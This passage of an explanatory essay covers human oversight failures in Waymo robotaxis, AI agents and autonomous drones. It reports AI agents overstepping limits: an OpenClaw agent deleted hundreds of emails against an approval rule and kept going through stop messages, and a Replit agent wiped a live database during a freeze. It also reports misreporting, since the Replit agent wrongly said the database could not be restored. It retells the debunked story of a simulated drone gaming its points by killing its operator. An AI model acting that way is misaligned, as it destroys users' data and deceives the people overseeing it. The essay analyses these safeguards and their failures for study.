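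Riders did need transport that evening, since the blackout had also curtailed trains and light rail. But Waymo could have let passengers finish their trips while refusing new ones and keeping empty cars out of the dark districts. Jain told the hearing that the cars had coped well at first and that the overload came in the evening. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency management department, remembered problems "almost immediately". Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* dates the first complaint about a stalled car to moments after the power failed at 2.30 p.m. Jain may still be right about when the overload began, since one stalled car is not a backlog. But Waymo had some warning, and it probably had hours to prevent the worst of the jam.

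Koopman's distinction between management and software is less clear than it sounds, because the rule to ask for confirmation was itself software. Waymo's main remedy was to change that rule, in effect taking a human out of the loop to make the fleet safer. The company sent the whole fleet an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively".

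Whether removing the check is wise depends on how often the helpers stopped a car from making a mistake. The check added little except delay if they almost always confirmed what the car was going to do anyway, but if they caught one dangerous crossing in a thousand, removing it lets such crossings go ahead. Waymo has logs that could show how often the helpers prevented mistakes, but it has not published them.

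The update also addresses only one of the causes that can make many cars need help at once. An earthquake could damage roads and bridges as well as the power supply, and hundreds of cars would then need help with rubble. Waymo told supervisors it had improved its ability to add staff during an emergency but would not give numbers. The city's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to feed their warnings to avoid an area directly into its software, which would turn cars away without a helper. Waymo's representative would not commit to this at the hearing. Since 1 July 2026, a state law has required robotaxi companies to run a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. A faster line lets the city report a stalled car sooner, but firefighters say remote staff sometimes cannot move a car even after the call gets through.

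### The software fault at school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars in Austin repeatedly stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it while its signals were still on. The first known cause was a software error that involved no mistake by a remote helper.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces the fault to a software release that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Because the cars are programmed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles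 between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

The Austin school district had by then counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. On 24 November, an NHTSA official emailed the company to ask whether it had done so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused, CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asked what criteria a company should use to decide when to stop operating, and pointed out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

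Waymo told Markey that its cars had been involved in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. That figure is an average over all kinds of driving, and a car can be safer overall and still be unsafe around school buses. Waymo can argue that withdrawing its cars would put riders into vehicles driven by people, but the district was asking it to do so for only a few hours on school days. Waymo could also have kept its cars off only the streets with bus stops during those hours, which would have disrupted its service less than a full withdrawal.

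### The helper who answered "No"

At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the correction took effect, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The fullest account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator.

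An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other vehicles then passed in the lane beside the bus. The Waymo sent its helpers "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle then passed in the lane next to the Waymo. A helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. A vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

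The car acted correctly until it received the helper's answer. This was the reverse of automation bias, because a machine accepted a person's wrong answer. The helper misjudged what was there, so the intervention failed the second of the five conditions for being useful. The link was working, so the mistake reached the car.

The report does not explain the helper's answer or name a probable cause. Markey's office asked whether the helper held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated pictures. Neither is a likely explanation. The helper worked at an American site, and Waymo requires all of its helpers to hold a licence. The stop arms were probably already out when the car sent its question, since it had stopped for the bus, so a picture a few tenths of a second old would still have shown them.

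The wording of the question may have contributed. It combined whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were active into one question with one answer, so a helper who was unsure about the lights could not separately confirm the bus. Passing vehicles may have briefly hidden the stop arms or made the scene look like ordinary traffic. Waymo measures its helpers on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage a quick reply. All of this is conjecture until the investigators publish more.

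### Why the car accepted the answer

All seven companies that replied to Markey said their cars would not act on dangerous advice. Markey's office wrote that the Austin case casts doubt on this. It does, but the claim may still be true of the kind of advice the companies had in mind. A car can check a suggested path against its sensors and reject it if it would hit a cyclist. In the Austin case, the helper in Michigan supplied a fact that the car had requested because its software had low confidence about it. The software had no basis for rejecting the answer unless it had high confidence that the helper was wrong.

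If a helper wrongly answers "yes" at a school bus, the car waits until the bus leaves or somebody corrects the error, but a wrong "no" may let the car drive into the path of a child. Waymo could therefore require more evidence for "no" than for "yes", for example by asking a second helper before a stationary car moves. The second answer would add less protection than it seems to, because both helpers would be looking at the same pictures and could miss the same stop arm, just as two Patriot batteries reported the same false missile. It would also double the work on these questions. The questions arrive together because school buses all run at about the same hours, but a company can use school timetables to plan for that, whereas it can't schedule around a substation fire.

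Under a simpler rule, the car would stay put whenever its own sensors give any sign of a stop arm, whatever the helper answers. Some cars would then wait needlessly behind a parked bus, annoying the drivers behind them. That is a minor drawback at a school bus stop, but as San Francisco found, cars that wait whenever they are unsure can block an ambulance when the traffic lights are out at hundreds of junctions.

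Waymo told Markey that it immediately withdraws a helper's certification after a mistake and requires retraining. Retraining may improve that helper's answers, but the next helper will get the same question and the same view.

Four of the five other vehicles passed the bus before the Waymo did, and presumably all five had human drivers. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the company had a better record around school buses than human drivers, who he said used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. Comparing totals cannot prove his point, because people drive past far more buses in Austin than Waymo cars do. A fair comparison would require counting how often each group meets a stopped bus.

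### The recall query of November 2026

The violations continued, and by late January the district had documented 23, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026), and schools in Atlanta had recorded nine. The NTSB is also examining a 25 March case in Austin, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

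On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the November 2025 fix had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Austin's early counts suggest the opposite, with 19 violations by late November 2025 and only four more by late January 2026. NHTSA must therefore be counting later incidents or other cities, or leaving out some of the early incidents.

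An incident after November does not necessarily mean that the correction failed. The correction stopped cars from moving off when they calculated that they were blocking a bus, but not when a person had told them that the bus's signals were inactive. The 12 January case was of the second kind, according to the NTSB, and would need a different remedy. NHTSA has said that it will determine the causes of the later incidents, but nobody has yet published how many involved a helper.

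Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and violations can occur without a citation. Waymo's recall report describes the first known case of the software fault, in September 2025, when a car drove on before a bus had retracted its stop arm. The company found the case through its own monitoring, and nobody had issued a citation.

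## The email agent that did not stop when told, February 2026

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she told an AI agent to wait for her approval before changing anything in her email. The agent deleted or archived hundreds of messages without asking, and it kept going when she ordered it to stop from her phone.

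### How an agent built on a language model works

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can't delete an email by itself, so an agent program runs it in a loop. The program sends the model a block of text containing the user's instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools, such as commands for searching or deleting email. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. If the reply is a tool request, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the block and sends everything back to the model, which chooses the next step. The run ends when the model replies without requesting a tool.

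The model keeps no memory between steps, so everything it needs has to be in that block. The block has a maximum length, called the context window, which engineers measure in tokens (a token is about three-quarters of an English word). Tool results take up most of the space. In an illustration from the AI company Anthropic, a user's request to a coding agent takes up 45 tokens, and one file the agent then reads takes up 2,400.

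Yue used OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through a chat app. Hers ran on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer. When a conversation nears the limit of the model's context window, OpenClaw replaces the older messages with a summary, as its *Compaction* explains. The full history stays on disk, but the model then receives only the summary and the unchanged recent messages. By default, the current version does this without telling the user.

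### Yue's account and her screenshots

Nearly all the evidence comes from posts Yue made on X on or about 23 February. By her account, the agent had worked well for weeks on a "toy inbox". Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that it was already archiving old mail from some other accounts when she asked it to check her real inbox too. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

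Yue's screenshots, which Willison (2026) describes on his blog, show that she asked the agent at 6.00 p.m. what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6.01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6.02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6.03. The agent kept issuing commands to clear old mail, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue then ran to the Mac mini and, as she later told the agent, "killed all the processes on the host".

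The number of emails the agent deleted is uncertain. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports more than 200, while Gizmodo wrote that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete emails. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* comes closest to a first-hand figure, quoting a message in which the agent said it "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds". That total includes archived messages, so the agent may have deleted fewer than 200.

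PC Gamer suggested the incident might not be real, because it seemed odd that Yue never sent the single word "stop". Nobody outside has published logs that would settle the question. A hoax is possible but unlikely, because the story embarrassed Yue (she called it a "rookie mistake") and OpenClaw's code from that month shows why the phrases she did send would have failed.

### How the instruction could disappear

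Yue's explanation was that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. Step by step, it would have gone like this:

1. The agent reads messages from the real inbox, and each one adds text to the window.
2. The text approaches the limit.
3. OpenClaw summarises the older part of the conversation, which includes Yue's instruction.
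4. The summary keeps the task of clearing out old mail and drops the condition that the agent must wait.
5. The model reads the summary, finds a task with no condition attached, and starts deleting.

The fourth step is partly inference, because Yue did not publish the summary, but it is plausible. The agent had her permission to archive mail in the other accounts, so a summary that described it as cleaning up her inboxes would have been nearly accurate, omitting only the exception for this inbox.

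Even a year of testing on a small inbox would not have revealed the problem, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the context window holds 200,000 tokens and an average email takes up 500. A test inbox of 50 emails needs only 25,000 tokens, so the program never has to summarise anything. A real inbox fills the window after about 400 emails, and Yue's instruction is then roughly 25 of the 200,000 tokens the program has to summarise. Waymo's check on dark traffic signals had similarly worked in every small blackout.

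The agent's own message is weak evidence against the explanation that it forgot the instruction. When Yue asked afterwards whether it remembered the instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question had just repeated the rule, so the model could have given this answer whether or not the rule had been in its context window during the deletions. A model's explanation of its earlier behaviour is newly generated text, and a poor substitute for a record of what was in its context window at the time.

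Yue was not fully sure of the cause either. When somebody suggested that other standing instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A leftover instruction like that would have made a summary that left out the condition more dangerous. Compaction is still the most likely cause, and the full history on her Mac mini could probably confirm it.

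### Why the stop messages had no effect

Losing the first instruction explains why the deletions began, but not why they continued after 6.01. Compaction keeps recent messages, and Yue's orders to stop were the most recent.

Yue's messages had probably not reached the model. According to a January 2026 version of OpenClaw's documentation, the program by default held ordinary messages sent during a run until the run ended, then passed them on together. If Yue had not changed that setting, the agent was not disobeying her, because it would not receive her messages until it had finished the task she wanted to stop.

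OpenClaw did have a faster way to stop a run. It checked each incoming message for a few exact words and, if one matched, aborted the run without consulting the model. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows the code before and after the incident. The older version listed six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The typed command "/stop" also worked. The word had to be the whole message, in capitals or not, so "STOP" would have ended the run but "STOP OPENCLAW" would not. The version Yue was running is not public, so this too is inference, but it fits her screenshots.

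Like the survey drone's pilot at Wallsend, Yue kept giving commands that probably could not work when one that would have worked was available. She saw the problem, judged it correctly and gave an order within about a minute of her first question. The fourth of the five conditions for a useful intervention failed because her command did not reach anything that could stop the agent.

The ways of stopping such an agent differ in what has to work for each of them.

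| Way of stopping the agent | What carries it out | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message, such as "Do not do that" | The model, after reading it | The message waits in a queue, or the model does not follow it |
| Exact stop word | The agent program | The wording does not match, or the program has hung |
| Killing the process | The computer's operating system | The operator is away from the computer |
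| Withdrawing the agent's access to the account | The email provider | The agent has other accounts or tools it can still use |

Only the first of the four ways to stop the agent depends on the model. The other three work from outside the model, although the stop word still relies on the agent program and the chat link. Killing the process is the most dependable, and it was the one that required Yue to run across her home or office.

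### A remembered rule and an enforced one

The instruction "Wait for my approval" was a chat message, so it worked only while it remained in the model's context window and the model followed it. A permission is enforced by separate software that checks each action before it happens and blocks whatever the user has not allowed, even if the permission is no longer in the model's context window.

OpenClaw already had such a mechanism. Its *Exec approvals* (2026), in a version dated two days before Yue's posts, describes a "safety interlock" for commands on the user's computer. A command runs only if the general policy and a list of permitted programs both allow it and, optionally, the user approves it. One setting skips approvals, but it is not known how Yue had configured hers.

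The check also has to distinguish between commands within the email program, because a list that permits the whole program allows deletions as well as searches. Asking the user to approve every command is safer in theory, but people who see dozens of prompts tend to approve them without reading.

After the incident, the agent recorded Yue's rule in a file called MEMORY.md. Tom's Hardware points out that text in this file survives compaction, so the rule is less likely to be lost again. However, the rule is still only a written instruction that the model might not follow, and the agent can edit the file.

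### Four safeguards and what they would cost

Read-only access would have prevented the incident. Yue wanted suggestions, which an agent can make without being able to change anything. Somebody would then have had to carry them out. Yue could have done so by hand, which is tedious for hundreds of emails, or approved a fixed list and had a simple script delete exactly those messages. She would also have needed separate permissions for each account, because the agent was properly archiving mail elsewhere. Read-only access does not protect privacy, however. Tom's Hardware notes that an email can contain hidden instructions from an attacker, and an agent that only reads one account may still act on them in another.

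If the agent had needed a new approval after every 20 deletions, Yue would have lost 20 messages instead of hundreds. But clearing 2,000 old newsletters would then take 100 approvals, and she would probably start approving without looking. A limit of 500 would be less tiresome but would not have helped her. The limit also has to count archiving and be kept where the agent cannot change it, such as with the email provider.

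A recoverable bin gives the user time to reverse an agent's deletions. Yue may already have had one. The commands in her screenshots were for Gmail, which normally keeps binned messages for 30 days, and the agent's comments refer to "trash". If the agent did move the messages to the bin, she had a month rather than a few minutes to prevent permanent loss. The bin takes up storage and temporarily keeps messages that the user wants gone, but these are minor drawbacks. Restoring messages takes some work because the agent's deletions are mixed up with the user's own, and archived messages are not in the bin. The bin offers no protection if the agent is also allowed to empty it, and it cannot recall an email that the agent should not have sent.

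With a remote kill switch, Yue would not have had to run to her computer. If the agent removed 200 messages at a steady 40 a minute between 5.59 and 6.04 (the times and the rate are assumptions), a switch pressed at 6.01 would have saved 120 of them. A switch barely reduces the agent's everyday usefulness, but it would also cut off the agent's other jobs halfway through, and it helps only if somebody is watching. If Yue had started the job and gone to dinner, only the other three safeguards would have protected her.

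Read-only access is clearly the best of these options when the agent only has to make suggestions, because it still has all the access it needs. The choice is harder when the user wants the agent to delete emails itself. In that case, a bin that the agent cannot empty, combined with a fairly generous limit, prevents most of the damage without requiring the user's constant attention.

### The coding agent that deleted a live database

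A recycle bin, from which deleted data can be restored, matters most when the harm happens too fast for anyone to stop. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin documented the incident on X as it happened, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed there that the agent had deleted the data.

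Yue had a few minutes in which a working stop would have saved part of her mail. Lemkin had no such chance, because a database command can erase everything at once, and he found out afterwards. The agent wrote to him that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds" and that he could not restore the database to an earlier state. He tried anyway, and it worked.

If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that was still there. Like the message to Yue about remembering her rule, the agent's statement was fluent and specific but deserved very little weight until somebody checked it. The backup could undo damage that no human in the loop had time to prevent, but it did not make the episode harmless. Restoring a database to an earlier state discards any legitimate changes made since then, and a business may be offline during the restore.

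Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began to separate the agent's development database from the live one, and announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change the code. Both changes limit the agent through enforced permissions. The separation adds a step to changing live data, which may bother people who like Replit for its speed, but the inconvenience is small compared with losing the data.

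### What OpenClaw changed

OpenClaw's developers responded to Yue's case within days, mostly by making the program recognize more phrases as stop commands. The first change added "stop openclaw", "stop don't do anything" and about a dozen other phrases, and made the program ignore punctuation at the end. It left out the first of Yue's three orders, "do not do that", and the developers included a test to check that this phrase would not end a run. They then reversed this, and the release notes list the phrase as a stop command, along with stop words in several other languages (OpenClaw, 2026). The finished release is dated 25 February, two days after Yue's posts (OpenClaw, 2026).

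All three of her messages would work today, but a stop phrase still has to be the whole message. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists the accepted wordings, and "stop deleting my emails" is not among them. Strict matching keeps the agent from shutting down when a user gives it a task such as "stop the newsletter from going out on Friday". But missing a real stop command can do more harm than stopping unnecessarily, because the agent can delete an inbox, while restarting a job usually takes only a minute or two. A large stop button in the chat would avoid the wording problem.

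The default for other messages has also changed, and they now go to the model at its next step instead of waiting for the end of the run. With this default, the model could have read "stop deleting my emails" during the run, though it would still have had to obey. According to OpenClaw, however, such a message does not interrupt a tool that is already running. If the agent has started a single command that loops through the whole inbox, the loop finishes before the model sees the message. For commands running in the background, the documentation advises users to ask the agent to kill them, so stopping them still depends on the agent.

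OpenClaw can now restore selected rules to the context window after each summary. OpenClaw's *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable* names two sections of the user's instruction file that it restores by default, one of them called "Red Lines". It is unclear whether the developers added this because of Yue's case. OpenClaw does not restore a rule typed into the chat, as hers was, unless somebody copies it into the file.

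Other companies' agents also separate the stop control from the conversation. Replit's *Message Queue* describes a queue where follow-up messages wait for the current task to end, and a separate Stop control that interrupts the task. Anthropic's Claude Tag, an assistant that people address by name in a group chat, recognizes a few exact words preceded by an exclamation mark. Each runs a fixed action instead of going to the model as a request. Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands* describes one that restarts a stuck session. The exclamation mark makes an accidental command unlikely, but a user in a hurry has to remember to type it.

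## The drone that chose its own aim point in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian attack drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line. Its operators had sent it towards a petrol station and had no radio link to it once it was in the air. Ukrainian investigators believe that software on board then picked the exact point to hit. By launching the drone, the operators gave up every means of stopping it, whereas Summer Yue could still run to her computer when her messages failed to stop her email agent.

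### Why jamming pushes drones towards autonomy

A pilot who steers a drone by radio must be able to send it commands and receive its video. Both armies in Ukraine jam these signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

The radio link tends to fail near the target, where the pilot needs it most. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 km from the drone, a jammer beside the target is 500 m from it, and both transmit with equal power, the jammer's signal is (10,000 ÷ 500)² = 400 times as strong as the pilot's at the drone. Buildings and hills also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends.

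Russia first answered jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and later with networks of drones that relay one another's signals. Ukraine put more of its effort into onboard AI. A drone that needs no pilot has no control link to jam, and it doesn't give away where its operator is. It is also harder to detect, because many drone detectors rely on radio signals. Three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who was advising Ukraine's defence minister, warned that detectors no longer protected people from a new version of the Molniya. The Molniya is a cheap Russian drone made of plywood, aluminium tubes and foam that carries up to 5 kg of explosives, according to 24 Kanal's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ*.

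Jammers can also block satellite navigation, so some Russian drones navigate by camera, using landmarks by day and the lights of main roads by night, as Beskrestnov explained in Novyny.LIVE's *Российские дроны с ИИ самостоятельно находят цели*.

Autonomy is also cheap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells an add-on module that locks on to a target. The company says the module multiplies hit rates by two to five and adds 10% to 20% to the cost of a drone. Even if it only doubled the hit rate and added 20% to the cost, each hit would cost 40% less (1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6). These are the seller's figures, but even at the 20% markup, the module would pay for itself if it raised the number of hits by just over a fifth.

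### Marking a target or naming a category

Drone makers have used onboard software in two ways. In the more common one, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy, a pilot finds a target on the video and marks it, and the software steers the drone into it. If jamming cuts the link, the drone keeps flying towards the marked object. This is close to what Scharre called "fail-safe", because the drone attacks only what a person has already approved.

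In the other arrangement, people choose an area and a category of object, and the software looks for something that matches.

| | Last-mile autonomy | Area and category |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the individual target | The pilot | The software |
| When a person last decides | Shortly before impact | Before launch |
| What that person has seen | Live video of the target | Maps, older pictures or reports |
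| What happens if jamming cuts the link | The drone continues to the marked target | Nothing changes, because there is no link |

Under either arrangement, nobody can cancel an attack once the link is lost. In tests that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September 2026, drones had to lock on to a moving vehicle from at least 500 m away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. At an assumed 100 km/h, a drone would cover 500 m in 18 seconds, but would take more than eight minutes to fly the 14 km from the front line to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Somebody could walk up to the target in either case, but far more can change in eight minutes.

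Weapons that choose a target after launch, such as the radar-seeking Harpy, existed before this war. But the Harpy finds radar stations by their signals, and the kind it targets is nearly always military. Recognizing a propane tank on camera doesn't establish whether it supplies an army or household kitchens.

The two arrangements can be hard to tell apart from outside, because both can use the same airframe, camera and computer. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade use a drone called Bumblebee, made by a company owned by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its AI helps to pick a particular target within a base, and the drone works with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human decides whether to use AI guidance. That could be true of both arrangements, since the people who sent the drone to Zaporizhzhia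 had also decided to use the technology.

### The attack on the petrol station

The fullest reconstruction is a New York Times investigation published on 24 August 2026. The drone was a Molniya flying in a group of about six, none of which were transmitting radio signals. Operators had directed it towards a particular petrol station. Its onboard software was supposed to select the final aim point, most likely the propane tanks that developers had trained it to recognise.

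Before reaching its aim point, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

None of the accounts explains why the drone hit the building. It may have been flying low. Beskrestnov estimates that autonomous drones can fly 20 to 40 m above the ground, where they are harder for radar to detect. An ordinary nine-storey block is nearly 30 m high. The software may also have been a factor, since software trained to find propane tanks may not recognize a wall as an obstacle.

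The Russian side chose to attack a petrol station, picked this one and decided when to launch. It also chose a drone that nobody could call back, and somebody decided which objects the software should look for. That left the software to choose a point within the site and a path to it. As far as anyone can tell, neither the operators nor the software was aiming at the apartment building.

The deaths were therefore only partly unintended. Anyone who aims explosives at the propane tanks of a working petrol station in the afternoon can expect to kill people. If the drone had cleared the building and ignited the tanks, it might have killed more. This sets the strike apart from the other cases of lost control, in which the operators did not mean to harm anyone or mistook friends for enemies.

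Petrol stations were a regular target that summer. Ukrainian News' *Russia attacks gas stations in Sumy and Zaporizhzhia* reports strikes on stations in Sumy and Zaporizhzhia on 25 June. On 6 July the regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, said Russian forces had been attacking stations in Zaporizhzhia since the morning, according to Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*. Censor.NET's *Occupiers attacked gas station in Zaporizhzhia* reports that three days later a drone set fire to another station in the city and killed one person. The fuel company Ukrnafta says Russian attacks destroyed more than 30 of its stations in the first seven months of 2026.

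### What a person in the loop could have done

At the drone's assumed speed, the operators had at least eight minutes to intervene, more than the crews in most of the other cases, but they could not use any of that time. They had no video to show them the problem and no link to send a command. The drone was designed to operate this way, so the first and fourth of the five conditions for a useful intervention were already unmet before launch.

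A pilot with a working video link could have seen the building and steered round it. That would have saved the people beside the wall but taken the drone to its intended target, where other people were buying petrol. A pilot could also have seen the civilians and turned away, but only if willing to abandon a target the Russian side had deliberately chosen. A human in the loop would have given the operators more control over this drone, but whether that would have protected anyone depends on what they wanted to do with it.

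Other safeguards would not have needed a pilot. The drone's designers could have given it a map of building heights, or had it abandon the attack if it could not find a clear path. They could also have fitted a receive-only antenna, so that operators could cancel the attack without the drone transmitting. Ukrainian jammers might have blocked the cancel command, and sending it could have exposed the operators' position. Those are real drawbacks for an army, but small ones if it wants to avoid killing civilians.

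### How strong the evidence is

Almost all of the evidence comes from the Ukrainian side. The investigation relied on air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage. They know these drones well, but Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians.

There is fairly strong evidence that nobody was steering the drones. Investigators found video cameras on them but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and air-defence crews detected no radio signals from the group. On 1 July, before the strike, Beskrestnov reported similar wreckage from a Molniya that carried only a camera and a computer, an arrangement he had previously seen on another Russian drone, the V2U, according to UNIAN's *Плохой знак*.

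The evidence that the software chose the target is weaker. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna might be following a programmed route. Investigators also found a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American chip company Nvidia sells from $249. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the module the "best evidence" that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI. But the same computer could be steering by landmarks or tracking a target that a person had marked. The module's contents, as described by Ukrainian specialists, are better evidence. They say it was unencrypted and that they read the terrain images loaded for navigation and the code listing which objects the system should recognize and attack.

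The evidence is weakest on what this drone was aiming at. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the investigation. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules inside were its own. The drone hit a wall on the way, so the point of impact does not show what its target was either. A drone programmed to fly to fixed coordinates could have crashed in the same place.

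Early reports also differ from the later account. On the day of the strike, the governor said the drone had hit the grounds of the petrol station, killing two people and injuring nine, according to Prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*. The death toll probably rose because some of the injured died later. The difference in location is harder to explain, though the building was close to the station and first reports are often imprecise. There were several strikes on stations that day, so it would help if investigators published the evidence linking this wreck to these deaths.

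No Russian official appears to have answered the findings. In May 2026, before this strike, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov was asked about Kyiv and said that Russian forces strike only "military or near-military" targets, as Rambler's *В Кремле назвали цели ударов российских военных на Украине* reports. *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026), published by Life.ru, a Russian outlet that receives state funding, presented the Molniya without antennas as a sign of progress. The article relayed Beskrestnov's post, so it does not independently confirm his claim.

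Bondar described the attack as the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting, though Rzeczpospolita reports that she made this conditional on the findings being correct. Her claim covers only Russian drones and civilian deaths. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested its own fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

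### From six drones to dozens a day

By 29 October Beskrestnov, who had become an adviser to Ukraine's president, was saying that dozens of such Molniyas attacked every day on the Zaporizhzhia front, according to Glavcom's *Росія почала застосовувати дрони, які самі знаходять цілі*. He is one official with a particular interest in the subject, and neither army publishes figures that could confirm his claim. He also described drones searching more broadly, following a road and looking for lorries, fuel tankers and other vehicles that might be military.

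Such a search can go wrong even with good software. Suppose a drone passes 200 lorries, four of them military, and its software flags 95% of the military lorries and 2% of the civilian ones. On average it would flag about 3.8 military lorries and 3.9 civilian ones, so roughly half of its possible targets would be civilian. A pilot who looked at each flagged lorry might catch some of these errors. But if the drone has no link, nobody can veto its attack the way the Patriot crews of 2003 could veto a launch.

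People in Zaporizhzhia have had to rely on physical defences. The city has put up roughly 240 miles (390 km) of anti-drone netting, and people have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The sheets may save the tanks, but a drone that cannot find its target might crash anywhere or attack something that looks similar. The outcome depends on the drone's fallback behaviour, which only its developers know.

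### Drones that jamming sent into other countries

Jamming can also cause harm by disrupting a drone's navigation, even when nobody is steering it by radio. In August 2025 a drone crashed in a field in south-eastern Estonia without hurting anyone. Estonian officials said that it was probably a Ukrainian drone bound for a target in Russia, and that Russian jamming had driven it off course.

About 20 Russian drones entered Poland the following month. Belarus suggested that jamming had made some of them lose their way, while the Polish government considered the incursion deliberate. The number of drones is weaker evidence against an accident than it seems, because one jammer can mislead a whole group at once. The Estonian case is more clearly an accident, since Ukraine had no reason to attack Estonia.

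These drones strayed because they relied on an external signal. Navigating by camera would make such diversions less likely, so autonomous navigation can protect bystanders even where autonomous target selection endangers them.

### The simulated drone that never killed its operator

The events in the best-known story about an autonomous drone and its operator did not happen. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone ordered to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. A human had the final say on each strike. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying missiles, so it killed the operator who kept refusing permission. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

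News outlets reported this as a real simulation. The Air Force denied running one, and within days Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken. He said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military and that the Air Force had never carried it out. People were still repeating the original version in 2026.

Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible. A system trained only to maximise points may find ways to score that its designers did not want, and researchers have seen this in games and other simulations. But his story gives no evidence of how often a military drone would do so, because no drone was trained or tested. By all accounts, the drone in Zaporizhzhia did roughly what its operators had launched it to do, but flew badly.

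### Who is for and against binding rules

The International Committee of the Red Cross considers a weapon autonomous if it selects and attacks a target without human intervention. Its user neither chooses nor knows exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Directive 3000.09, the United States' policy on autonomy in weapons, has a very similar definition: systems that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

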